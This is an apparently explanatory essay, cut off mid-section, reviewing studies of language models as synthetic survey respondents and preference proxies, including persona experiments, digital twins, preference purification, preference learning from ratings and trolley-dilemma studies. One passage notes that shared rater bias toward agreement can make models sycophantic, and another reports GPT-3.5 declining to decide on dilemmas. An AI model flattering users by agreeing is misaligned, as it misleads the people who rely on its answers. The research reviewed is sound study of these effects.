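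The program that scores a model's answers can also make the model look biased. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) used a program to rate how positive 12,933 model answers about brands were. The language of the question explained 26.5% of the variance in scores, but only 5.1% after Żatuchin removed English. English had received 591 of the 668 negative scores, and it was the only one of the eight languages in which developers had trained the program to rate sentiment. The models may have written more negatively in English, or the program may have recognised negative remarks better there.

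In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two language models rewrote 1,000 complaints in the styles of 36 personas, and a third system estimated each version's probability of a monetary remedy. Among versions of the same complaint, the persona explained 0.04% of the variance in the estimates, and differences in the persona's effect between complaints explained another 1.54%. The choice of rewriting model explained 47.1%. A study with only one rewrite per persona could easily have mistaken the effect of the rewriting model's wording for prejudice against the person complaining.

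## When differences between people are mistaken for noise

Judges who give different sentences in the same case are noisy, but voters who choose different candidates may all have chosen well. Differences like those between voters are called heterogeneity, and the purpose of an election or a survey is to measure them.

A language model that gives uniform answers removes real differences between people along with the noise. Suppose 60% of a town's residents support a new bus lane and 40% oppose it, but a model told to answer as a resident outputs "yes" every time. A researcher who asks it 1,000 times will find 100% support with a margin of error of zero, overstating the true figure by 40 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 real residents would usually be within 3 points of the truth.

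Yet the same model does well if the task is to guess what one particular resident thinks:

| Method | Matches a randomly chosen resident | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 60% | 100% |
| Answers "yes" 60% of the time at random | 52% | about 60% |

The first method guesses individuals better because it always predicts the majority, but it describes the town far worse because it leaves out the 40% in the minority. A study that scores only guesses about individuals would still rate the first method higher.

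Survey answers also contain some occasion noise. An ideal stand-in for human respondents would leave this noise out and keep the lasting differences between people, but researchers can't separate the two when a survey asks each person only once.

### A synthetic copy of 14,000 people

Researchers and companies already use models in place of survey participants. They give the model a description of a person, called a persona, tell it to answer as that person, and treat the result as a "synthetic respondent".

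In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) compared synthetic respondents with the people they were meant to represent. They wrote a persona for each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, using 31 of the participant's own answers. These answers gave the person's country, nine circumstances such as age, education, income and health, and how important the person considered 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other survey questions as that person, on subjects including trust, immigration, religion and climate change.

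For each question, Suchecki and Florès measured how much of the variation in the answers they could predict from the persona. In the table, the variance of people's answers is set to 1.

| Source of the answers | Total variance | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Correlation with the actual person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual people | 1 | 0.192 | 0.808 | – |
| A random person with the same profile | 1 | 0.192 | 0.808 | 0.192 |
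| The average of people with the same profile | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.436 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.872 | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.279 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.615 | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.259 |

The second and third rows are benchmarks that follow approximately from the human figures. Two people with the same profile share only what the profile predicts, so their answers correlate at about 0.192. The average answer for a profile, the conditional mean, predicts a person's answer better than one other person's answer does. Suchecki and Florès estimated it with a regression on other participants' answers, and their estimates correlated at 0.436 with people's actual answers.

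The persona explained too much of the variation in the models' answers for the models to be answering like random people with the right profile. Their answers looked more like averages, correlating with the conditional mean at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini), compared with 0.44 for real people's answers.

But the models' answers were poor averages. True conditional means would have varied much less and predicted people's answers better. The persona produced about three times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that only about half of the persona-driven variation in each model's answers followed the pattern in people's.

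Much of the rest seems to arise because the models read the persona too literally. When one of the listed values resembled the question, the models relied on it heavily. The importance of caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, but only 25% in people's answers, where country mattered more. The persona produced over five times as much variation in both models' answers about whether children should learn obedience as in people's answers. Many people value following rules but don't think obedience is the most important thing to teach a child.

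Suchecki and Florès compare this behaviour to the simple, consistent rules that Dawes studied. The prompt's layout may have encouraged it, since the values always came just before the question.

### Taking information away

Another of their experiments helps distinguish averaging from imitation. If a researcher shortens every persona, a model that imitates random people should give answers that vary as much as before, because a shorter description doesn't change the population. A model that answers with the average should give answers that vary less, and with no persona at all, it would give the same answer for everyone.

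Suchecki and Florès took 1,000 of the personas and, for each question, removed the three attributes that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers. The variance of the answers fell from 0.61 to 0.43, and the share of answers giving the most common option rose from 45% to 55%, as expected if the model was averaging.

It also means that a synthetic survey can look more certain when the model has less information about the people it represents. A researcher who saw 55% of respondents agree on an answer could not tell from the answers alone that the personas lacked the most relevant information.

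### Whether the missing variation was noise

Asking the model again restored little of the missing variation when Suchecki and Florès put each question to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, at a temperature of 1. The variance between repeated answers was 0.098, or 12% of the 0.808 variance in people's answers that the persona did not explain.

Even if the repeated answers had varied more, they would not have reproduced the stable differences between people. A person who is more religious than others of the same age, country and values will usually still be so next month. A model that gives a religious answer on one run and a secular one on the next has occasion noise, and averaging more runs removes that noise without revealing anything about the person.

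Some of the unexplained human variation is also occasion noise, and it would be good for a model to lose that part. Suchecki and Florès did not measure how consistent the survey participants were, but they calculated the implications of different levels of consistency. Even if half of the variance in people's answers is noise, and the persona explains another 0.192, about 0.31 is left for lasting differences between people with the same profile. That is still more than all the unexplained variation in either model's answers. If 30% is noise, the lasting differences come to about 0.51.

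Noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in answers to a typical question to explain, on its own, why GPT-5-mini was so much more predictable than people. The models have therefore almost certainly lost real differences between people as well as noise.

They also lost unusual combinations of views. Suchecki and Florès calculated how many independent patterns the 15 answers contained, from 1 if all the answers moved together to 15 if they were unrelated. People scored 9.7, Gemini 5.0 and GPT-5-mini 5.3. A synthetic respondent's opinions are therefore easier to predict from one another than a real person's.

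This matters even to a researcher who doesn't care about individuals. A political party might want to know how many voters are both religious and in favour of immigration. A synthetic survey could get the percentage for each trait right and still be badly wrong about how many voters have both.

### An average in the wrong place

If the models' answers had been centred correctly, a researcher could at least have trusted the averages. But the average synthetic answer differed from the average human answer by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini, ignoring direction. These are some of the shifts, in standard deviations of people's answers:

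| Attitude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | +0.79 | +0.64 |
| Personal responsibility for climate change | +0.66 | +0.54 |
| Trust in other people | −0.56 | +0.49 |
| Belief that people try to be fair | +0.17 | +1.06 |
| Belief that the country needs loyalty to its leaders | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| Satisfaction with life | −0.09 | +0.02 |

The models' answers about political interest were both less varied than people's and shifted towards greater interest. "Quite interested" made up 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 33% of people's. While 55% of people said they were hardly or not at all interested, only 5% of Gemini's synthetic respondents and 8% of GPT-5-mini's did. A campaign that relied on these answers would greatly underestimate the number of uninterested voters.

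Gemini's answers had an average squared distance of 0.829 from the conditional mean, compared with 0.808 for real people's answers. So Gemini's answer was, on average, no closer to the mean for a profile than the answer of a single real person with that profile. By the error equation, the squared shifts account for 0.242 of Gemini's 0.829. With the shifts removed, Gemini's average squared distance falls to 0.587, which is 27% smaller than real people's, and GPT-5-mini's is 46% smaller than real people's. Suchecki and Florès could remove the shifts only because they already had human answers to the same questions.

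*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar combination of strong bias and low variance on each topic. It also reports that the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next, and calls the whole pattern "machine bias".

Critics of synthetic respondents had mostly worried about social bias, in which a model's answers represent only one part of society. If a model always answered like a young graduate in a large city, a researcher could identify this once and correct for it afterwards. Machine bias would be harder to handle, because a researcher who learned that a model was too liberal on immigration would still know nothing about its error on religion.

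Suchecki and Florès found shifts that were less random than this. Both models tended to make respondents more politically engaged, more concerned about the climate and less authoritarian than real people, and the two models shifted in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. But the shifts ranged in size from almost nothing to more than a standard deviation, so a researcher can't use the error on one question to correct another, even if the direction is partly predictable.

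Either pattern is a problem for the idea that models simply inherit the biases of the people they learned from. The models' answers are compared with the survey participants' own answers, so an error that both shared would not show up as a shift. The shifts are errors that the models added, or that they learned from people unlike the participants.

### Differences within groups and between groups

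Losing the variation within groups can make groups look more different from each other than they are. Suppose that group A supports a policy by 60% to 40%, that group B opposes it by the same margin, and that the groups are equally large. A model that always gives a group's most common answer would produce these results:

| | Group A in favour | Group B in favour | Everyone in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
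| People | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Model | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The overall figure is exactly right, so a researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that the model works. But the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100. Group membership explains 4% of the variance in people's answers and all of the variance in the model's.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found a milder version of this in real data. They gave four models demographic descriptions of people who took the General Social Survey in the United States or the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The models exaggerated the influence of demographics on answers for nearly every combination of question and group. For example, political leanings explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers.

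More capable models were no better. The strongest ones stereotyped at least as much as the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. No model predicted individuals better than the best simple statistical method tested. The models at best tied with the lookup table on the American questions, and they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline on the international ones.

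Averaging explains only part of this. A model that had perfectly learned the most common answer for every group would have matched the table everywhere. These models removed the variation within groups but didn't reliably give each group's most common answer.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call the loss of variation within groups "flattening". According to the summary in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), *Plausible but Not Valid*, they argue that models can't reliably portray identity groups and that a persona with a single attribute collapses into one of a few generic characters. In the example above, flattening and exaggeration are the same fault, because everyone in group A becomes alike and so does everyone in group B, which leaves only the difference between the groups.

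The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reached similar conclusions when it tested synthetic respondents against its own surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. One chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal. Suchecki and Florès note that longer reasoning did not help much, as Pew found similar rates of agreement with real people at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

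Not every test finds that models exaggerate differences between groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work and their attitudes to change, then changed one detail of a profile at a time. Changing whether the employee was a manager moved the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the employee's education moved them by 0.33, less than the real difference of 0.44. The exaggeration may therefore be worse for political and moral questions, where stereotypes are more familiar, than for questions about someone's job.

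The same models' answers still varied too little across questions. A synthetic employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. A simple program could almost always tell a synthetic employee from a real one.

The best model also did no better than ordinary statistics. It scored 0.81 on a scale that combined six kinds of similarity to human data. A statistical method that used no language model, and only reproduced the frequencies and correlations of other employees' answers, scored 0.82. Real answers scored 0.89.

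Such differences can affect a study's conclusions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, that were absent from the human data. Four were statistically significant in the synthetic data, which shows how answers that are too tidy can make a false theory look well supported.

### More detail about each person

A persona with 31 attributes leaves out most of a person's life, so models may produce average answers only because they have too little information about the person. Fewer people fit a longer description, so the average answer for that group should be closer to the individual's.

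Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this with "digital twins", each a model of one real person, based on that person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 studies with preregistered analyses, they compared people and their twins on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only 0.20, according to the abstract reposted by The Living Library. The twins' answers could therefore predict about 4% of the variation in people's answers (0.20 squared). The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model given no information about the person.

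Most of the 500 answers seem to have added little. Suchecki and Florès report that twins in this study had an accuracy of 0.748 with all 500 answers and 0.746 with demographics alone. In a separate reanalysis of the collection of twins, Florès found 0.757 with 500 answers and 0.765 with demographics alone. That sample was too small to rule out an improvement in correlation.

Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. Suppose people rate a product 3, 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale, in equal numbers. A twin that always answers 4 will never be wrong by more than 1 point, but you can't tell from its answers who likes the product more.

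More detail can even add bias. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory that worked on the twins, reports that richer personas made the answers more progressive. It also says that the twins captured some of the relative differences between people, though they struggled to predict individuals exactly.

These results count against the idea that the models average well and only lack information. If a model correctly combined all its information about a person, 500 relevant answers should have noticeably improved its predictions. But the form of the information may matter. Park and colleagues (2024), whom Suchecki and Florès cite, built simulations of people from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted the interviewees' other survey answers better than versions that had only demographics.

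### Where synthetic respondents do better

Interest in synthetic respondents began with a much more favourable result. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys and asked how each had voted for president. As *AI-generated survey data*, a review of the research, reports, the answers correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the participants' actual votes across three elections. (The correlation is of a kind designed for choices between two options.)

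This doesn't contradict the weak correlations in later studies, because a vote for president is unusually easy to predict. If 95% of people with a certain profile vote the same way, a model that always gives their most common answer will misstate the result for that profile by only 5 points, compared with 40 in the bus lane example. Suchecki and Florès cite work by Sen and colleagues (2026) on the 2024 election that supports this explanation. Telling the model about attitudes such as party identification and ideology helped the simulation most.

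Averaging also does less harm when the researcher wants to compare products rather than people. Maier and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how likely shoppers were to buy new personal-care products, using 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses. Models asked for a number from 1 to 5 tend to give the same few numbers, so the researchers let the model answer in its own words. A program then compared the meaning of each answer with a statement written for each point on the scale, and converted the result into a spread of ratings.

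Suchecki and Florès report that this method reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90% as well as repeating the human survey would, and gave a realistic spread of answers. PyMC Labs, a consultancy, did the work with the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive. Both have a commercial interest in cheaper market research, so an independent test on other kinds of product would be valuable. The ranking also depends on each product's average rating, so it would not show whether the model could predict which shoppers liked which toothpaste.

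*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) reports cautiously positive results for four models that answered a European survey about AI. Some of the models reproduced the spread of people's answers, the order of age and education groups, and differences between countries. The models did worse on opinions about specific uses of AI at work. A model could also put groups in the right order but get their levels wrong.

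Their study also shows the trade-off from the bus lane example in real data. Conventional statistical models trained on the survey predicted individuals' answers best, but their predictions varied much less than the actual answers. Some language models came closer to the real spread but predicted individuals' answers less accurately. A wide spread doesn't necessarily mean the predictions are good, because random or biased answers can vary widely too.

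Suchecki and Florès likewise see some uses for synthetic respondents, including testing questionnaires, exploring ideas and comparing broad groups. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, although it had no role in the study. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that comparing groups is risky. When they used the models to choose which group a company should target, the choice was wrong in half of the American cases and most of the international ones.

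Some of the lost variation between people may still exist in models before post-training. Suchecki and Florès cite a comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026), who used questions from a Pew survey panel. Base models matched the distribution of people's answers more closely, and preserved demographic differences better, than the assistants built from them. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training can narrow the range of a model's answers.

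## Whether a stand-in for human preferences should keep human biases

A model that reproduced people's answers perfectly would also reproduce their framing effects and other biases. Whether this makes it the wrong stand-in for them depends on what it is used for.

Suppose a patient has to choose between surgery and radiation for a tumour. Surgery gives patients more years of life on average, but 10% die within a month of it. She chooses surgery if the doctor says that 90% of patients survive the first month, but radiation if the doctor says that 10% die in that month. A hospital could use a model as a stand-in for patients like her in three jobs.

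The first job is predicting what patients will choose. Suppose 80% choose surgery after hearing the survival rate and 50% after hearing the mortality rate. A hospital planning its operating theatres needs both figures. A model with no framing effect might predict 65% in both cases, which would be wrong by 15 points each time.

The second job is reporting what patients say they want, which may differ from what they do. The patient might say in a survey that she wants whichever treatment gives her the most years, then turn down surgery when she hears how many people die. An accurate report would include both her survey answer and her answer to each version of the doctor's question. A model that left out the contradiction would make her look more decided than she is.

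The third job is working out what she would want on reflection, for example once she noticed that the doctor's two sentences mean the same thing. A model that copies her framing effect fails at this, because its advice would depend on which sentence the doctor used. Always choosing surgery or always choosing radiation would remove the effect, but consistency alone doesn't show which she would want. Removing noise doesn't help, because Kahneman's noise-free program would still copy the framing effect.

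### The argument for correcting preferences

Many behavioural economists would treat the patient's inconsistent choices as mistakes and look for her reflective preference by asking what she would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They call it preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's version, a mistake is a decision that a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

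The main argument for purification is that it judges people's choices by their own standards, as an adviser does when pointing out that one of two energy tariffs costs less for the same gas. The adviser helps the customer get what they already want, whereas a parent who limits a small child's chocolate overrules what the child wants.

Infante and colleagues accept the tariff example because the tariffs can be ranked by price, regardless of what the customer thinks. The patient's treatments have no such ranking. Surgery offers more years on average and radiation a smaller risk of dying next month, and the proxy has to find out how to weigh one against the other.

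### Choices that conflict across descriptions

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a more cautious rule that doesn't assume a hidden preference. They separate the options from circumstances that shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as the wording, the order of the options or an anchor. They count one option as unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances.

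This rule doesn't rank surgery and radiation, because the patient picks surgery after one of the doctor's sentences and radiation after another. But if she could also go without treatment, and never does so when either treatment is available, then both treatments are unambiguously better than none. A proxy that follows the rule would reject leaving her untreated and report that her choices between surgery and radiation conflict. The rule can rank fewer options for people who are more strongly affected by framing.

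To get a more definite answer, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that a person made without understanding the options. A short test might show that the patient took "10% die" to mean 10% every month. Her refusal of surgery would then have been a decision about a much more dangerous operation, and only her choice of surgery would count. By this definition, only misunderstanding the options counts as a mistake, so if the patient understood both sentences and still reacted differently to them, there would be no grounds for discarding either choice.

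The doctor could also show her both sentences and ask which choice she stands by. Bernheim and Rangel object that her answer is one more choice, which may depend on how the doctor words the question. If it conflicts with her other choices, someone has to decide why it should count for more, and asking her again raises the same problem. Going by the choice she makes most often is no better, since researchers can invent any number of wordings and the clearest one may be rare.

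The objection is less serious in practice than in theory. Seeing the sentences together may make her notice that they are equivalent, and Bernheim and Rangel themselves accept better understanding as a reason to trust one choice over another. But if her answer then depended on which sentence came first, seeing them together would not settle which choice to trust.

### Whether there is a consistent preference to find

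Infante and colleagues doubt that removing mistakes would always reveal a consistent preference. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye, and his choices will depend on the display just as Joe's do.

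If a rational person must have a definite preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and there would be no reason to think Joe had held it all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser trapped inside an ordinary human psychology, without a psychological account of how such an agent would reason.

Like SuperReasoner, the patient might find, even with perfect information, that neither the extra years nor the smaller immediate risk clearly matters more. A proxy's confident recommendation of surgery would then be based on a preference she doesn't have.

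*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) defends the idea behind purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. On this view, the patient's refusal of surgery could be a mistake because it clashes with her wish for as many years as possible, whether or not any part of her mind reasons perfectly. This helps if the rest of her attitudes clearly favour one treatment, but if she could make them consistent in several ways, coherence alone doesn't determine which she should choose.

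### Is loss aversion a mistake?

In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who received the mug as a gift and then said at what prices they would sell it, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see a good reason for the difference. But, as Infante and colleagues point out, the gap does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

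Whether a stand-in keeps human biases can affect which medical treatment a patient receives. Infante and colleagues describe a 2001 proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and have only the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. The doctor would first fit prospect theory to these answers. Prospect theory describes how people actually choose, including the extra weight they give to losses and the way they distort probabilities. The doctor would then remove the extra weight and the distortions, and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

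Suppose an operation has an even chance of adding six healthy years or costing four, and the patient's answers imply that losses count double for her. The operation's value to her is then:

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 × 4 = −1

Without the doubling, the result is 3 − 2 = +1, so the doctor would operate, although the patient's own answers pointed to a refusal. This correction serves her well if the doubling was a mistake, but the doctor has overruled her if it expressed how much she would mind losing healthy years.

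To separate options from circumstances, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else made the decision. If losing her health would make the patient miserable for years, it would do so whoever chose the operation, so a proxy should count that misery. But a proxy can leave out her reaction if she reacts badly only because the question contains the word "lose", since that reaction won't affect her life after the operation.

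Loss aversion can therefore be partly a preference and partly a mistake. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never gave the loss-averse answer in the study by Bini and colleagues, but that doesn't necessarily make them better proxies. The patient's refusal looks the same whether she dreads the loss or dislikes the word, so a model trained only on her choices can't separate the preference from the mistake.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

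Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person with two functions. A reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns those scores into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

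For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Here are five explanations of the patient's choices:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Surgery | Well, except after hearing the mortality rate |
| Radiation | Well, except after hearing the survival rate |
| Surgery after one sentence and radiation after the other | Perfectly |
| The opposite of whatever she chooses | As badly as possible |
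| Nothing in particular | By a fixed rule |

All five predict the same choices, so watching her for longer would not help to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

When several theories fit the facts equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The last three explanations need little more than a description of her behaviour, while a sensible account of her wishes must also specify when she makes mistakes and how large they are. Simplicity also can't rule out opposite explanations, because "she wants to live and chooses fairly well" is about as simple as "she wants to die and chooses fairly badly".

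These comparisons depend on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complex rests on an informal argument. But the basic result doesn't depend on simplicity. Unless an observer assumes something about how people err, their behavior is compatible with any wishes. Whatever a proxy then does for someone, some possible set of wishes would make the outcome at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

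Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set would let a program infer the rest from data.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that uses a few assumptions to infer people's preferences and errors together. It assumes that people may hold false beliefs, sometimes choose at random, and give too much weight to immediate rewards. In one common model of this impatience, a reward d days away is worth 1 ÷ (1 + d) of its full value. A person would then take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 would feel like $55. But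 the same person would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two would feel like about $3.44 and $3.23.

The program observed a simulated person who went out to eat three times and ended up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. It allowed for the possibility that the person wanted to eat at the café but gave in to temptation when passing the doughnut shop, and it put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. A version that did not allow for temptation inferred from the same choices that the person preferred doughnuts.

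Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar walks. They rated giving in to temptation, or taking a detour to avoid it, as the most plausible explanations. But they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, so they had more evidence than the program did.

These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because the program's designers decided in advance which errors were possible. The conclusion was also uncertain, with a probability of only 0.59. That probability rose when Evans and colleagues assumed that people choose less randomly.

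An observer of the surgery patient would need a similar assumption. Assuming that frightening words distort choices more than reassuring ones would favour surgery, but someone who thought reassuring words make people overlook real dangers would reach the opposite conclusion from the same choices.

### What training on ratings does with errors and disagreement

When developers train a model on human ratings, they usually give each answer a single value and assume that raters deviate from it at random.

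Random errors cancel out as ratings accumulate, but biases that raters share do not. One such bias is a preference for agreement, which can make models sycophantic. When raters share a bias, more ratings only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse errors and disagreements together as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the ratings but isn't available to the training method, such as a rater's biases, identity or mood. They prove that training still ranks answers by their average value if the hidden context adds independent random errors from the same distribution to every answer, except with some unusual distributions. Other kinds of hidden context can change the ranking.

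They also prove that, if data is unlimited and every pair of answers is compared equally often, training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot to describe the operation, and 100 raters compare three descriptions. Sixty rank the survival rate alone first, then both rates, then the mortality rate alone. The other 40 distrust reassurance, so they rank both rates first, the mortality rate alone second and the survival rate alone last. The table shows how often each description wins.

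| Description | Against survival only | Against both rates | Against mortality only | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both rates | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Mortality only | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Training would favour giving both rates, although 60% of raters rank the survival rate alone first. Giving both may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But this result depends on the hospital including "mortality only", which nobody ranks first. Without that option, "survival only" would have won by 60 to 40.

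Comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications and could mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning it adds 1.2 units per user on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of raters prefer an answer without it, so training discourages mentioning the grant.

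Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from such comparisons alone. They don't think the average is always ideal, because a few people with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else.

Their partial remedy is to train a model to estimate a spread of values for each answer instead of a single value. They tested it on a collection in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in estimated value for the helpfulness ratings, 77% for the harmlessness ratings, and only 53% when the two were mixed. A wide spread can therefore indicate that something unrecorded is affecting the ratings, but not whether it is a bias developers should correct or a disagreement they should respect.

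### Moral dilemmas: errors or different values

The same uncertainty arises when a model's own choices differ from people's. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) gave 41 moral dilemmas to three OpenAI models. In the best-known one, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. Across all the dilemmas, the models chose to intervene in 64% of their answers, compared with 52% for people.

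The 64% understates the gap for the newer models because GPT-3.5 supplied 60% of the answers and refused to decide about a quarter of the time. Engel and colleagues counted those refusals as not intervening. GPT-4 intervened 79% of the time and o3-mini 76%. The human figures came from earlier experiments and from a website of trolley puzzles, whose visitors may not be typical of the public.

Part of the gap is a prediction error. When Engel and colleagues asked models to estimate what people would choose, the models underestimated how often people refuse to sacrifice one person for others. For a proxy that has to predict choices, this is bias in the strict sense, because there is a true refusal rate and the estimates fall below it.

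But the models also favoured intervention more than they estimated people would. Suppose people intervene 50% of the time, while a model estimates 60% and itself intervenes 80% of the time. Correcting the estimate would remove an error of 10 percentage points, but the model would still have to intervene 30 percentage points less often to match people. That difference could reflect a different view of when a sacrifice is right.

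An unusual moral view is not in itself an error. A contradiction would be better evidence of a mistake, and GPT-4's answers appear to contain one. It consistently pulled the lever but rarely agreed to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Yet it consistently agreed to kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. A utilitarian who cared only about the number of lives saved would push the man, and someone who objected to using a person merely as a means would spare the patient.

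The wording of the questions may have contributed. Engel and colleagues added a closing sentence to dilemmas that were not trolley problems, such as one stating that pulling the lever would save five patients. This sentence mentions the lives saved but not the life lost, so what looks like a moral judgment could be a framing effect.

Most people accept pulling a lever to divert a trolley but not pushing a man in front of it, although both actions kill one person to save five. This may be a bias if physical contact shouldn't matter. But many philosophers see a moral difference, because the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track is a side effect. Designing a proxy to "correct" people's answers so that they depend only on the number of lives would mean taking a side in that dispute.

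Instructions did not reliably make the models intervene at the same rate as people. When Engel and colleagues told the models to treat human dignity as absolute, o3-mini's rate fell to 13%, far below people's, while GPT-4 still intervened 70% of the time. When they told the models to balance dignity against the number of lives saved, o3-mini intervened 73% of the time and GPT-4 89%.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. The economist Alvin Roth reproduces the abstract of the study's published version in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026). According to that abstract, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people among four models from other companies, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias.

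Comparing a model with an average also hides disagreement among people. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments with the spread of human judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models matched people only where people largely agreed. When a dilemma divides people evenly, a proxy that predicts or reports their judgments has to preserve both sides. A proxy that works out what a particular person would want on reflection needs information about which side that person takes, which even a perfectly accurate average would not provide.

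## Checking and correcting model answers with human data

A hospital that uses a model to predict patients' choices can check the predictions by asking some of the patients. It can also use their answers to correct the model's average, and combining the two sources can give a more precise estimate than the patients' answers alone. In most applications so far, the gain in precision has been small.

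### Why more model answers do not help

Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of patients with a certain tumour would choose surgery. The true share is 56%, but a model that reads patients' records predicts surgery for 62% of them on average. The table shows the 95% confidence interval the hospital would calculate from the model's predictions alone.

| Records the model has read | 95% confidence interval |
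|---|---|
| 100 | 52% to 72% |
| 1,000 | 59% to 65% |
| 10,000 | 61% to 63% |

Only the first interval contains the true share. If the model reads more records, its average becomes less noisy and the interval narrows around 62%, but the 6-point bias remains. Wei and Zhu (2026) warn in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that more synthetic answers can make bias look "deceptively precise".

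### Measuring and subtracting the bias

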